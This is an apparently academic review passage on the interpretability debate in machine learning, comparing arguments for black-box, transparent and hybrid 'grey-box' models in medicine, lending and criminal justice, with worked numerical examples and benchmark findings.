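Accuracy can be high even when the prediction makes no sense. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. They also tried to rule out differences in lighting, angle and clothing.

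Durán denies that any of this justifies believing, from someone's face, that they are a criminal. The current version of his theory has three groups of indicators: an algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the judgement of the wider research community. The face classifier does well only on technical performance.

This verdict is surely right, but it weakens the claim that tested accuracy is enough. People reject the classifier because of what they already believe about faces and crime, which is a theoretical judgement. London distrusts such judgements because surgeons once relied on one to justify mastectomy. An explanation might also help people make the judgement. Durán thinks transparency does little here, but concedes in a footnote that a supporter of post-hoc explanations could use them to argue that the network had ignored everything scientifically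 relevant in the pictures.

### What people want an explanation for

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a distinct black-box problem. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want it only as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination. If they can achieve those ends another way, they don't need to read the model.

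A lender that wants to know whether its model is unfair to women can compare how often the model rejects men and women who would have repaid. Glenn Rodríguez could likewise have contested his parole score by running the formula, without understanding it. The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* (2023) summarises a similar argument by Pierce and colleagues, who hold that accuracy is enough for treating the current patient, and that the best reason to want an explanation is that it may improve the care of future patients.

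Krishnan's argument works well when people know what they are looking for, as when they compare men and women. The pneumonia researchers were not looking for a rule about asthma, but they found one because they could read a model.

Some goals may require reasons as well as accuracy. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, accurately predicting who will benefit more helps save lives, but the patient who is refused may want to know why, and to challenge the decision if the reason is bad. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) makes this objection to London, arguing that fair procedures for allocating scarce medical resources require explainability. Krishnan could answer that the patient needs the hospital's reasons for its policy, but not necessarily an explanation of the model's calculations. That answer would satisfy a patient who thinks the policy is unfair, but not one who suspects that the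 model made a mistake about her.

### The robot surgeon

A simple argument for accuracy comes from a thought experiment presented at the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in 2018. The audience, which included leading figures from finance, robotics and machine learning, had to imagine needing tumour surgery. According to Business Reporter's *When it comes to AI*, they could choose a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of killing them, or a robot that could explain nothing but had a 2% chance. All but one voted for the robot.

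With those numbers, the robot is the clear choice because it would save 13 more patients in every hundred. But the example assumes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin disputes. It leaves out the option of a robot that has a 2% death rate and can explain itself. Business Reporter, like Rudin, asks why the robot has to be a black box.

It also assumes that somebody knows the risks. If the human surgeon takes the emergencies and the robot takes the routine cases, their death rates depend on the patients as well as the surgeons, which is the same problem as in the asthma case. Even a fair comparison leaves some uncertainty, because two deaths in 100 operations are compatible with a true risk of up to about 7%. That is well below 15%, so a modest trial could settle this case, but it could not settle one with rates of 3% and 2%.

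Finally, the patient in the example is choosing a risk for herself. A prisoner or a loan applicant doesn't get to choose the model, and may need an explanation to contest its prediction. The vote shows that people who can choose will give up an explanation for a large gain in safety, but it is weak evidence of what an institution owes to people who have no choice.

### When a less accurate model might help more

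The surgeon example measures success by deaths, which patients care about directly. A diagnostic model's accuracy affects patients less directly, because a doctor has to decide what to do with its output. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) argues that a less accurate model can therefore lead to healthier patients if doctors understand it better.

An invented example shows how. Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of patients correctly by themselves. A black box is right about 95% of patients, but doctors distrust it and follow it only half the time. A readable model is right about 90%, and doctors follow it nine times out of ten. If they are no better at choosing when to follow one model than the other, and ignore both regardless of how hard the case is, the results for 1,000 patients are:

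| | Correct when doctors follow the model | Correct when they ignore it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 475 | 400 | 875 |
| Readable model | 810 | 80 | 890 |

The readable model is the better choice even though it is less accurate. Whether doctors behave like this is an empirical question. Hatherley and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. It is especially common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. Doctors' goals also vary. In interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine themselves.

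Hatherley and colleagues add that a blanket preference for accuracy may also be a lethal prejudice. This is a strong reply to anyone who would choose a model by accuracy alone, but it is weaker against London, who asks for trials that measure patients' outcomes. If the readable model in the table did better in such a trial, London could accept it. The reply does undermine the inference from "less accurate" to "more dangerous" when nobody has run the trial, and Hatherley and colleagues note that even the most accurate systems lack evidence of benefits to patients.

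Doctors may also trust a model too much. Véliz and colleagues warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a decision aid is. They suggest transparency might protect against it but present this as an open question. If doctors followed a readable model more often because they found its reasons persuasive, they would also follow it more often when it was wrong.

### A different hospital, a different year

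A test shows how a model performed on particular patients at a particular time. The result can be misleading if there is distribution shift, meaning that the data the model is used on differ from the data it was built or tested on. Blackman and Veerapen quote the case of a model for detecting eye disease in diabetics. It outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was so poor. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

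This is a weak point in London's comparison with drugs. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, although patients differ, whereas a model also depends on local cameras, record-keeping and habits. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

A model can become unreliable even if it doesn't change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black-box algorithm that assesses how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when a scan is unclear, the algorithm correctly treats their postcode as a sign of serious disease. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still uses the postcode. If 60 of every 100 unclear scans from the area used to come from patients with serious cancer, and now only 20 do, an algorithm that still calls all 100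 serious produces 80 false alarms instead of 40.

The hospital may not notice unnecessary operations, because once surgeons have removed a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would ever have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues say that only a randomised trial, not the indicators of computational reliabilism, could reveal these operations. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) replied to critics that the list of indicators was never meant to be complete and that people could add to it. A recent local trial could be one addition, but the hospital would have to know when to run it.

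Blackman and Veerapen respond that failures like these come from the model's training data, and that a readable model can have the same fault. They recommend openness about how developers built and tested a model, so that a doctor can check whether her patient resembles the people in the data. This would help with age or ethnicity, but a table of patients' ages would not have revealed the lighting problem in Thailand. A readable model does have an advantage in the factory case, because someone who knew that the factory had closed could find and remove the postcode rule without waiting for a trial.

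### Are people any more transparent?

Supporters of black boxes often reply that human decision-makers are opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people are often mistaken about their own motives and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. Nobody asks a doctor to explain what her neurons were doing before accepting her diagnosis. They say that demanding this kind of detail from a machine is a double standard.

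Blackman and Veerapen extend the point from doctors' minds to medical knowledge. By one estimate, up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom that is given no biomedical explanation. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them every day and patients consent to the resulting treatments.

Black-box models differ from drugs and doctors in some relevant ways, however. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she has some idea of why she chose it for this patient. For instance, she may know that she would not have prescribed it to someone very unlike the trial participants. With a black-box model, she may be unable to give even that kind of reason. Véliz and colleagues observe that how an algorithm works depends on people, while how aspirin works is a fact of nature. It is reasonable to ask an algorithm's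 designers for a clearer design, which nobody can ask of a molecule or a brain. A faulty model could also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while a doctor with a bad habit harms only her own patients.

These are good reasons to hold machines to a higher standard, but that standard could be stricter testing instead of explanation. London points out that a computer model's reliability is easier to measure and improve than that of a doctor's judgment. A hospital can run a model on 10,000 old cases overnight, but it can't test a doctor that way.

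Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments published so far count against black boxes that make decisions by themselves, but do not show that AI has to be explainable when a doctor makes the final decision. They say the doctor should treat the AI's output as one opinion among several and weigh it against everything else she knows about the patient.

This conclusion relies heavily on the doctor. Durán and Jongsma likewise expect physicians to judge whether a system's outputs are reasonable. But Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use this research to argue that explanations don't ensure that doctors will catch errors, but it is just as much a reason to doubt that doctors will catch a black box's errors. A trial would need to compare the doctor alone, the model alone and the two together to measure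 how much protection the doctor provides.

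## The view that partial transparency is enough

Supporters of the middle position agree with Rudin that an unexplained prediction can do serious harm, and with London that doctors and many other people manage without complete explanations. They claim that making a complex model fully transparent is neither possible nor necessary, and that a readable part together with a check on the whole model's behaviour is enough.

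A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the rest. For example, someone who thinks that large networks will always be opaque could conclude that courts should never use them. The philosopher Jordan Joseph Wadden mostly argues that full transparency is more than medicine needs, while the computer scientist Advait Sarkar argues that it is probably out of reach. Engineers have built models with a readable part and measured what they gain and lose, which is the most direct evidence on whether such a part is enough.

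### Colleagues B, W and G

Wadden (2021), in *What Kind of Artificial Intelligence Should We Want for Use in Healthcare*, looks at systems that recommend what to do, such as whether to remove a growth from a patient's breast. Wadden's three criteria are that these systems must not endanger informed consent, endanger patients' trust, or demand more explanation than the healthcare system can bear.

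Wadden argues that black boxes undermine informed consent and trust. Consent is informed only if the doctor discloses the relevant facts and the patient understands them. If nobody knows why a system recommends surgery, the doctor can't disclose the reason, and the patient can at best agree without giving informed consent. Wadden also argues that a patient's trust in her doctor doesn't easily transfer to the doctor's tools. A patient may accept a machine's help with a diagnosis but refuse to let it choose her treatment, and some groups are already wary of healthcare as a whole.

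Wadden argues that white boxes require too much explanation. Wadden repeats London's point that medicine often works without theory, and adds that some scans are hard to read even for experienced radiologists. An accurate system might be unable to explain its reading of such a scan in terms of anything the human eye can see. Wadden also expects explainable systems to be less powerful, partly because producing explanations takes time and energy.

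That leaves grey boxes, which Wadden compares to human colleagues. Suppose a doctor with a difficult case has time to consult only one of three people:

- Colleague B is astoundingly accurate but walks away without explaining herself, and many patients refuse her advice.
- Colleague W can take hours over one question. He makes sure that everyone understands his reasoning, and patients happily accept his recommendations when they finally arrive.
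- Colleague G is fairly quick and fairly good at explaining, though she sometimes uses jargon that even the doctor can't follow. Most patients accept her advice.

Wadden would ask G, and concludes that healthcare should aim for grey boxes.

As it stands, the consent argument would also rule out informed consent to lithium, which patients already give even though how the drug works is still uncertain. Wadden's comparison of black boxes with colleagues is more convincing, because colleagues can at least explain why they recommend a drug for a particular patient.

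The case against white boxes is weaker. Attaching a separate explanation method to a black box takes extra computing, but a GAM needs none because its curves are the calculation itself. The thought experiment has a similar flaw, since W is slow, whereas a short rule list runs faster than a neural network. People usually suspect readable models of being less accurate, but Wadden never says that W is less accurate than G. As with the robot surgeon, the argument depends on whether readable models predict worse.

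Wadden considers one objection, that a doctor can question a colleague further but can't question the opaque part of a machine. Wadden replies that designers can adjust how grey a system is to suit its use, and that a colleague's answers don't give direct access to her mind either. This makes the position flexible, but it is also vague because Wadden offers no measure of greyness and doesn't say how much a given decision allows. If half of a system is readable but the other half produced the recommendation for a particular patient, her doctor can tell her no more about it than he could with a black box.

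### A race against complexity

*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) argues more generally that full transparency is out of reach. It starts from the finding that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of an explanation. An explanation can therefore grow only a little, however large the model becomes. If a reader can take in 20 numbers, an explanation could include one in 50 parameters of a model with 1,000, but only one in 50 million of a model with a billion. Better formats, such as pictures, help somewhat, but in any given format, an explanation of a larger model has to leave out more.

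Access to the model's parameters doesn't solve this, because they mean little until someone summarises them and puts them in context. The training data is also too large to read. Sarkar calculates that checking the labels of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for image research, would take 50 people nearly 300 working days at 30 seconds a picture. Reading the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take 1,000 people almost four years.

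Sarkar then argues that losing this race is "less problematic than it seems". Models are often useful before anyone can explain them. Explanations also cost money to develop and compute, and customers will probably prefer a cheaper model to a more explainable one. In interviews and diary studies about media recommendations and search suggestions, people rarely wanted explanations in daily use. People also accept very incomplete explanations from each other. A mother who asks her son why he ate his brother's dessert can be satisfied with "because he stole a sausage from me first", without an explanation of what happened in his brain.

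Most of this evidence concerns low-stakes tasks. Sarkar accepts that explanation is essential where errors can do serious harm, as in diagnosing disease or predicting reoffending, and notes that people may use the same general model for both trivial and serious tasks. The argument is therefore a good reason to leave search suggestions unexplained, but not parole decisions.

The point about compression is also less decisive than it looks. Sarkar mentions that the equations for fluid flow ignore individual particles, but engineers use them to predict many flows. An account can therefore leave out nearly everything and still be accurate if it describes the system at the right level. Whether anyone can find such a level for large neural networks is a question for the researchers who try to reverse-engineer them.

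Sarkar doesn't think partly readable models will be enough either. Sarkar compares researchers' reactions to the five stages of grief, classing Rudin's view as denial and some structural fixes, which force a large model to include readable steps, as bargaining. Sarkar concludes that none of the approaches can succeed by itself, but that together they may help people live with models they can't explain.

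### Making "partly transparent" precise

A lender can't comply with a rule that its model should be "fairly transparent" unless it has something to measure. People who build grey boxes have proposed two things it could measure.

One standard for what counts as an explanation is sufficiency. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) ask for sufficient explanations, meaning that any two cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. "You missed a payment in the past year" is sufficient if the lender refuses everyone who missed one, but "Your income is low" is insufficient if some people with equally low incomes get loans. The popular methods that fit a small linear model around one case usually fail this test, because users don't know how good the fit is or how far from that case it holds.

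Coverage is the share of cases that the readable part decides, which many papers call "transparency". Together, coverage and sufficiency give "partly transparent" a definite meaning. With a model that has 60% coverage, six applicants in ten get the complete rule behind their decision, and a black box decides the other four cases.

Coverage matters because the readable part of a model can be accurate but apply to few cases. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) reports that existing methods for learning sets of rules often produce very accurate rules that apply to fewer than 10% of cases. A seller could truthfully advertise such rules as readable and 95% accurate, even though they would apply to fewer than one customer in ten.

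Neither measure accounts for length, so a list of 400 rules could score well on both and still be too long for anyone to check. A usable standard therefore needs at least three numbers: the accuracy of the whole model, the coverage of its readable part, and the size of that part.

### Two rules in front of a black box

Hybrid models answer some cases with readable rules and send the rest to a black box. Tong Wang introduced one such design, the hybrid rule set, in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018). Wang and Lin generalized it in *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019). They reasoned that the most accurate model overall need not be the most accurate on every kind of case, so a few simple rules might do just as well on the easy ones.

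Their hybrid rule set handles each case as follows:

1. If the case matches any rule in the "yes" set, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if it matches any rule in the "no" set, predict no.
3. Otherwise, send it to the black box.

The black box already exists when training starts, and the method needs only its predictions. A hospital could therefore build rules around a commercial model without learning how that model works. The training algorithm looks for the rules that minimise

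$$\text{error} + \alpha_1 \times \text{number of conditions} - \alpha_2 \times \text{coverage}$$

The error is measured across the whole hybrid, including the cases that the black box decides. The designer chooses $\alpha_1$, the penalty for longer rules, and $\alpha_2$, the reward for covering more cases. If $\alpha_2$ is 0.1, a gain of ten percentage points in coverage offsets one more point of error. If $\alpha_2$ is 0.1 and $\alpha_1$ is 0.002, an extra condition has to reduce the error by 0.2 points or raise coverage by two points. A very large $\alpha_2$ produces a model with only rules, and a very large $\alpha_1$ leaves only the black box.

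The search begins with no rules and repeatedly adds or removes one. At each step it picks accuracy, length or coverage at random and tries to improve it. Early on, it sometimes accepts a worse set of rules so that it doesn't get stuck. It also skips rules that match too few cases to justify including them.

Wang and Lin built a second version with a linear model in place of the rules. The linear model scores each case, predicts yes above an upper threshold and no below a lower one, and leaves the cases in between to the black box. Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, extended this to problems with more than two possible answers. Each answer has its own linear model, which scores the case, and the black box takes any case where no score leads by a clear margin.

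A designer can vary the two weights to produce a series of hybrids and plot their accuracy against coverage. Wang and Lin did this for four tabular datasets, and the shape of the curve differed from one dataset to another.

On census records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, accuracy hardly fell until coverage passed 50%. One hybrid with only two rules covered 71.6% of people and had an overall accuracy of 85.0%, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone. On a survey about young people's exposure to violence, two rules covered 80% of respondents, and the hybrid's overall accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 90.4% for the black box. That difference is a tie, since it amounts to one or two people in a test set of about 800. Beyond 80% coverage, accuracy dropped quickly.

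On the other two data sets, accuracy fell steadily from the start as the rules took over more cases. One task was to predict whether drivers would accept a coupon, and the other whether New York police would frisk someone they had stopped. The gap between the models was large on the coupon data, where the best black box was right 77.4% of the time and the best fully readable model 67.8%.

Wang and Lin also tested ordinary decision trees with fewer than 30 end points, and one of them matched the hybrid's 85.0% on the census data while covering everybody. This makes the hybrid's result less impressive. Its readable part was much shorter, but a lender or a court might well prefer a somewhat longer tree to a black box that decides more than a quarter of cases.

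Both census rules also predicted a low income. One covers people aged 41 or under who are not married, work less than 40 hours a week and have no capital gains. So the black box made every prediction of a high income. A lender with a hybrid like this might be able to explain most of its refusals but none of its approvals. If the rules only approved people, the lender couldn't explain any refusals, even with the same coverage.

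### What 60% coverage costs

An invented example shows where the loss of accuracy comes from. Suppose a hybrid's rules decide 60% of cases and are right about 88% of them. The black box would have been right about 90% of those same cases, and it is right about 80% of the rest, which are harder. For 1,000 cases the results are:

| | Cases the rules cover (600) | Other cases (400) | Total correct |
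|---|---|---|---|
| Black box alone | 540 | 320 | 860 |
| Hybrid | 528 | 320 | 848 |

The hybrid is right 84.8% of the time instead of 86.0%, so 60% coverage costs 1.2 percentage points. In general,

$$\text{loss} = \text{coverage} \times (\text{black box's accuracy} - \text{rules' accuracy})$$

where both accuracies refer only to the cases that the rules cover. Here that is 0.6 × 2 points. How well the black box does on the other cases makes no difference, because it decides them either way. If the rules are better than the black box on the cases they cover, the loss is negative and the hybrid beats the black box.

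In the same example, however, the black box decides only 40% of the cases but makes more than half of the hybrid's mistakes (80 of 152), and nobody can see why it made any of them. This is likely to happen whenever the rules handle the easy cases. People with borderline applications have the most reason to ask why they were refused, but they are also the most likely to get no answer.

With a hybrid, however, the lender knows which decisions to check. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) suggests that an organisation could certify the rules and have a committee of experts check the black box's decisions. In the example, the committee would have to review 400 cases instead of 1,000. This is a practical version of the claim that a readable part plus a check is enough, although the check now has to work on the hardest cases.

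### Choosing the coverage in advance

Wang and Lin's method doesn't let a hospital set a minimum coverage, such as 70%. The hospital can only raise the reward for coverage and check the result. Ferry and colleagues found that repeated runs with the same settings gave very different coverage, because the search is partly random. On one set of census data, coverage jumped from zero to about 50% when the reward passed a certain value.

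Their own method, HybridCORELS, adapts the CORELS algorithm, which finds provably optimal rule lists. The user sets a minimum coverage, and the algorithm rejects any list below it. Of the remaining lists, it finds the one with the best combination of training accuracy and length.

HybridCORELS has two versions. One trains the black box first, then chooses rules that can correct some of its mistakes. The other learns the rules first, then trains the black box with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover. At a moderate setting, a mistake on one of these cases counts about 2.7 times as much as a mistake on any other. This specialisation raised the black box's accuracy on those cases by up to 2.3 points, but too much of it could make the black box worse.

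Ferry and colleagues also offer a theory of why a hybrid might predict new cases better than a black box alone. Both parts have to learn from the same limited supply of training cases, and a case that goes to one part can't reveal mistakes in the other. Let $C$ be the coverage, $M$ the number of training cases, and $H_s$ and $H_c$ the numbers of simple and complex models that the training could choose from. Apart from two small corrections, the chance of ending up with a hybrid whose error is above $\varepsilon$ is at most

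$$H_c \left( C + (1-C)e^{-\varepsilon} \right)^M + H_s \left( (1-C) + Ce^{-\varepsilon} \right)^M$$

The left-hand term is about the black box. Each training case goes to the rules with probability $C$ and otherwise tests the black box. A black box that is wrong more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time gets each such test right with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon}$. The bracket, raised to the power $M$, is therefore an upper bound on the chance that any one such black box gets through training without a visible mistake. With 1,000 training cases and an $\varepsilon$ of 5%, this bound is about one in 50 billion at 50% coverage but one in 130 at 90% coverage. The right-hand term does the same for the rules, and it shrinks as coverage grows.

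The sum is smallest at some intermediate coverage, which Ferry and colleagues call a "sweet spot". This coverage is lower when the black box is more complex, because a larger choice of complex models requires more data to rule out the bad ones. It is higher when there is more training data, because the black box then needs a smaller share of it.

The theory explains why coverage might affect performance on new cases, but Ferry and colleagues warn that the bound is loose and that the best coverage in practice has to be found by experiment. The bound also assumes that some hybrid makes no mistakes, which is unrealistic for noisy outcomes such as rearrest. At zero coverage it becomes uninformative, because it allows for mistakes by rules that no training case has tested, even though no case would ever reach them. The theory therefore doesn't prove that a hybrid beats a standalone black box.

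The experiments are more useful. On two sets of census data, HybridCORELS reached about 70% coverage with no loss of accuracy compared with the black box. On the Broward County records, the version that trains the rules first did slightly better at intermediate coverage than the black box alone. One such hybrid was right about 68.1% of defendants on held-out data and covered 42.7% of them with three rules:

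1. If the person is aged 30 or over and has no prior offences, predict no rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 24 to 30 and has more than five prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person is aged 30 or over and has one to three prior offences, predict no rearrest.
4. Otherwise, ask a random forest.

The fully readable lists that Angelino and colleagues trained on data from the same county averaged 66.5% accuracy. The hybrid seems to gain a percentage point or two by sending more than half of the defendants to a model that nobody can follow, though the comparison is rough because the two studies prepared and divided the data differently. A judge could reasonably decide that the gain is too small to justify using that model for so many defendants.

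### Who gets a readable decision

None of those three rules applies to anyone under 24, so every defendant below that age goes to the random forest, while many older ones get a decision they can read and dispute. This difference was unintended and arose because the cases easiest to settle with a short rule mostly involved older people.

Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, studied this problem by training thousands of models with each of four methods for building hybrids, using three data sets that included the Broward County records. For each model, they compared coverage across groups by age, sex and race. For example, if the rules decide 80% of men's cases and 50% of women's, the gap is 0.3.

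The gaps were largest when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%, where both parts of a hybrid decide a substantial share of cases. Several gaps were close to 1, meaning that the rules decided nearly every case in one group and almost none in another. With Wang and Lin's type of hybrid, African-American defendants in the Broward County records generally had lower coverage than other groups.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues examined many hybrids of nearly equal accuracy, an approximation of the Rashomon set, and checked whether each sent the same person to its interpretable part or its black box. At intermediate coverage, a considerable number of people got a readable decision from some models and a black-box decision from others. Whether these people get an explanation depends on which model the developer happened to choose.

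The gap between groups was fairly easy to fix. Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed HybridCORELS so that it rejected any rule list whose coverage differed by more than five percentage points between groups in the training data. The change had little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. It shrank the gaps on new data considerably, but the arbitrariness for individuals remained about the same.

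These results weaken any defence of a hybrid model that cites only its overall coverage. Wadden's criteria concern each patient's consent and trust, and a patient whose case goes to the black box does not benefit when 70% of other patients can read the rule applied to them. A hospital would at least have to report coverage for each group and decide what it owes to patients who get no readable rule.

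### Decision trees that can pass

Schwartz and colleagues built hybrid models from decision trees, in which some end points give an answer and others pass the case to a black box. A patient can follow the path to either kind of end point, so even someone whose case goes to the black box can see why it went there.

The simplest of their three methods grows an ordinary decision tree and then chooses, for each end point, whether to use the tree's prediction or pass the cases to the black box. Suppose 100 training cases reach an end point, and the tree would get 20 of them wrong and the black box 12. If the designer sets a penalty of 0.05 mistakes for each case passed on, the total for passing is 12 + 5 = 17, which is less than 20, so the method passes the cases on. If the penalty is 0.1, the total is 22, so the method uses the tree's prediction.

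Their other two methods take the black box into account while building the tree, and one of them searches for the best tree almost exhaustively. But on average over 15 data sets, all three methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Schwartz and colleagues also proved that if the black box is equally accurate everywhere and the ordinary tree is close to the best of its kind, the simple method can't be more than 12.5 points worse than the best possible hybrid tree. That guarantee is much weaker than the experimental result, and it doesn't hold if the black box is far better on some kinds of case than on others. Still, an organisation that already has a tree and a black box can probably combine them with little effort and lose very little accuracy.

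### Naming the parts of a bird

Rules and trees need named features, so they can't work directly on a photograph. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals with this in two stages. A neural network first turns a picture of a bird into a list of concepts that people understand, such as a red wing or a hooked beak. A second model then predicts the species from the concepts alone. If the network labels a brown wing as red, an expert can correct the concept and see how the prediction changes.

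The stage that finds the concepts remains opaque, so a birdwatcher can see that the network detected a hooked beak but not how. She can still check that detection against the picture, which would be much harder with unnamed numbers.

The second stage is supposed to be readable, but designers commonly use another neural network for it. In the baseline model that Schwartz and colleagues used for a standard collection of 200 bird species, this network has about 60,000 parameters. The concepts in such a model have names, but nobody can follow how the network combines them.

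The concepts can also carry information beyond what their names describe, a problem researchers call leakage. It arises when the network gives each concept a graded score instead of a yes or no. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the network gives "red wing" a score of 0.81 for one and 0.84 for the other. The second stage can learn to tell the species apart by that difference, which might really reflect the shape of the tail or the trees in the background. A user would read "red wing" in both cases and not know what the prediction was based on. Training both stages together may encourage leakage, because it reinforces any signal that improves the final answer.

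Restricting each concept to yes or no removes the fine differences in score but also discards information that the second stage could have used legitimately. Schwartz and colleagues replaced the second stage with a decision tree that checks at most eight of 112 yes-or-no concepts per picture. To recover the lost accuracy, they sent the pictures the tree couldn't settle to an ordinary image network. This hybrid was as accurate as the baseline with graded concepts, and the tree decided 57% of the pictures.

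For those pictures, the path through the tree sufficiently explains how the concepts led to the species, but not how the pixels led to the concepts. The remaining 43% went to a network that works directly from the pixels and uses no named concepts. The tree can also have up to 256 end points, too many for most people to keep in mind at once.

Greybox XAI, which Adrien Bennetot and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a similar design for images. A neural network identifies the parts of an object in a picture, and a logistic regression predicts what the object is from the list of parts. For example, wheels, handlebars and a saddle would each add to the score for "bicycle", and a user could see how much each one added. Bennetot and colleagues reported that the combination was accurate on several data sets.

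The two stages were trained separately, which should reduce leakage, because the first network isn't rewarded for encoding extra information about the final answer in its list of parts. As in a concept bottleneck, the opaque stage is the one that processes the image. If it mistakes a shadow for a wheel, the regression will give a clear explanation based on a wheel that isn't there.

### A black box as a teacher

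A grey-box model can also use its opaque part only during training. Emmanuel Pintelas and colleagues described such a design in 2020 for cases where labelled data is scarce. A lender, for example, might have 500 old loans with known outcomes and 5,000 applications without them. A black box learns from the 500 and predicts outcomes for the 5,000, and a readable model then trains on the enlarged dataset. On data from education, finance and medicine, they found that the resulting model performed about as well as a black box and considerably better than readable models alone.

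This resembles a post-hoc explanation, because in both cases a simple model learns from a black box's predictions, but here the simple model makes every decision. Its fidelity to the black box therefore no longer matters, and any refused applicant can read the actual calculation that led to her refusal.

The black box produces most of the labels used to train the rule-based model, and how it arrives at them remains opaque. If the black box has learned that asthma protects people from pneumonia, the rule-based model will learn the same mistake. But a doctor who reads the rules could find the mistake and remove it. Pintelas and colleagues call their design a grey box, but only its training is partly opaque. The finished model is a white box if it is small enough to read.

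## Whether transparency costs accuracy

All three views depend partly on how accurately interpretable models predict. If these models usually match black boxes, meeting Rudin's demand for them sacrifices almost no accuracy, and London's worry about missed cancers rarely applies. If they usually fall short, hybrids and other grey boxes become more attractive. DARPA drew its chart of the trade-off without any data, but researchers have since compared interpretable and black-box models on hundreds of data sets.

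### What to measure

*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) defines the trade-off as the claim that for some real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa. Benchmarks can't settle whether the trade-off is necessary, because even if a black box outperforms the readable models on a hundred data sets, someone may still find a better readable model for each of them. Benchmarks can only compare existing readable models with existing black boxes, but hospitals and lenders still need that comparison because they have to choose from existing methods.

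The accuracy gap between readable models and black boxes depends heavily on which readable model is tested. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets. In 137 of these, the answer was a number, such as a price. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), the GAMs built from thousands of tiny trees, did best on them, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models did worst. On the other 79 data sets, which had yes-or-no answers, EBMs were slightly ahead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The benchmark included no black box, so it can't show a trade-off by itself. But it does show that a study whose only readable model is linear will overstate the accuracy lost to readability, at least when the answer is a number.

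Interpretability is harder to measure than accuracy. The same benchmark measured it by counting the non-zero weights in linear models and the branching points and end points in decision trees, but it did not compare trees with linear models, because the counts have no common unit.

Andrew Bell and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by testing how well people understood models instead of counting the models' parts. They built models for two real policy problems and gave people tasks with right answers, such as anticipating a model's output or picking out its most important feature. They also asked people how well they thought they understood each model. Black boxes could be as explainable as interpretable models by these measures, and the researchers found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They suggest this is because the interpretable models had weaknesses of their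 own as explanations, and because more information about a model may confuse people, who then do worse on the tasks.

The study is a good reason not to assume that people understand a model just because it is a type considered readable. It is weaker evidence that black boxes are safe to use, because a person can guess a model's usual output and name its main feature without knowing about a rule that affects only a few people. The doctors in the pneumonia project needed to find the asthma rule, and a good general impression of the model would not have revealed it.

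### Tabular data

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand from more than fifteen years earlier, in which simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. Predictive power here means the improvement over always guessing the most common answer. Suppose that guess is wrong for 300 patients in 1,000, and a complex model is wrong for 100. A simple model with 90% of the complex model's improvement avoids 180 of the 200 errors that the complex model avoids, so it is wrong for 120 patients, 20% more than the complex model.

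More recent studies have used improved readable models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular data sets. They tuned all the models extensively, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This rules out the idea that every gain in readability lowers accuracy, but black boxes could still have a small average advantage that twenty data sets might not reveal.

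*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026), a much broader systematic review covering 143 papers and 430 data sets, found that neither type of model consistently performed better on the most commonly reported measures. Neural networks tended to do better on data sets that were larger or had more features, though their advantage narrowed over the years. GAMs remained competitive, especially on small data sets. But many of the papers did not fully report how complex their networks were, so some GAMs may have been compared with weak networks.

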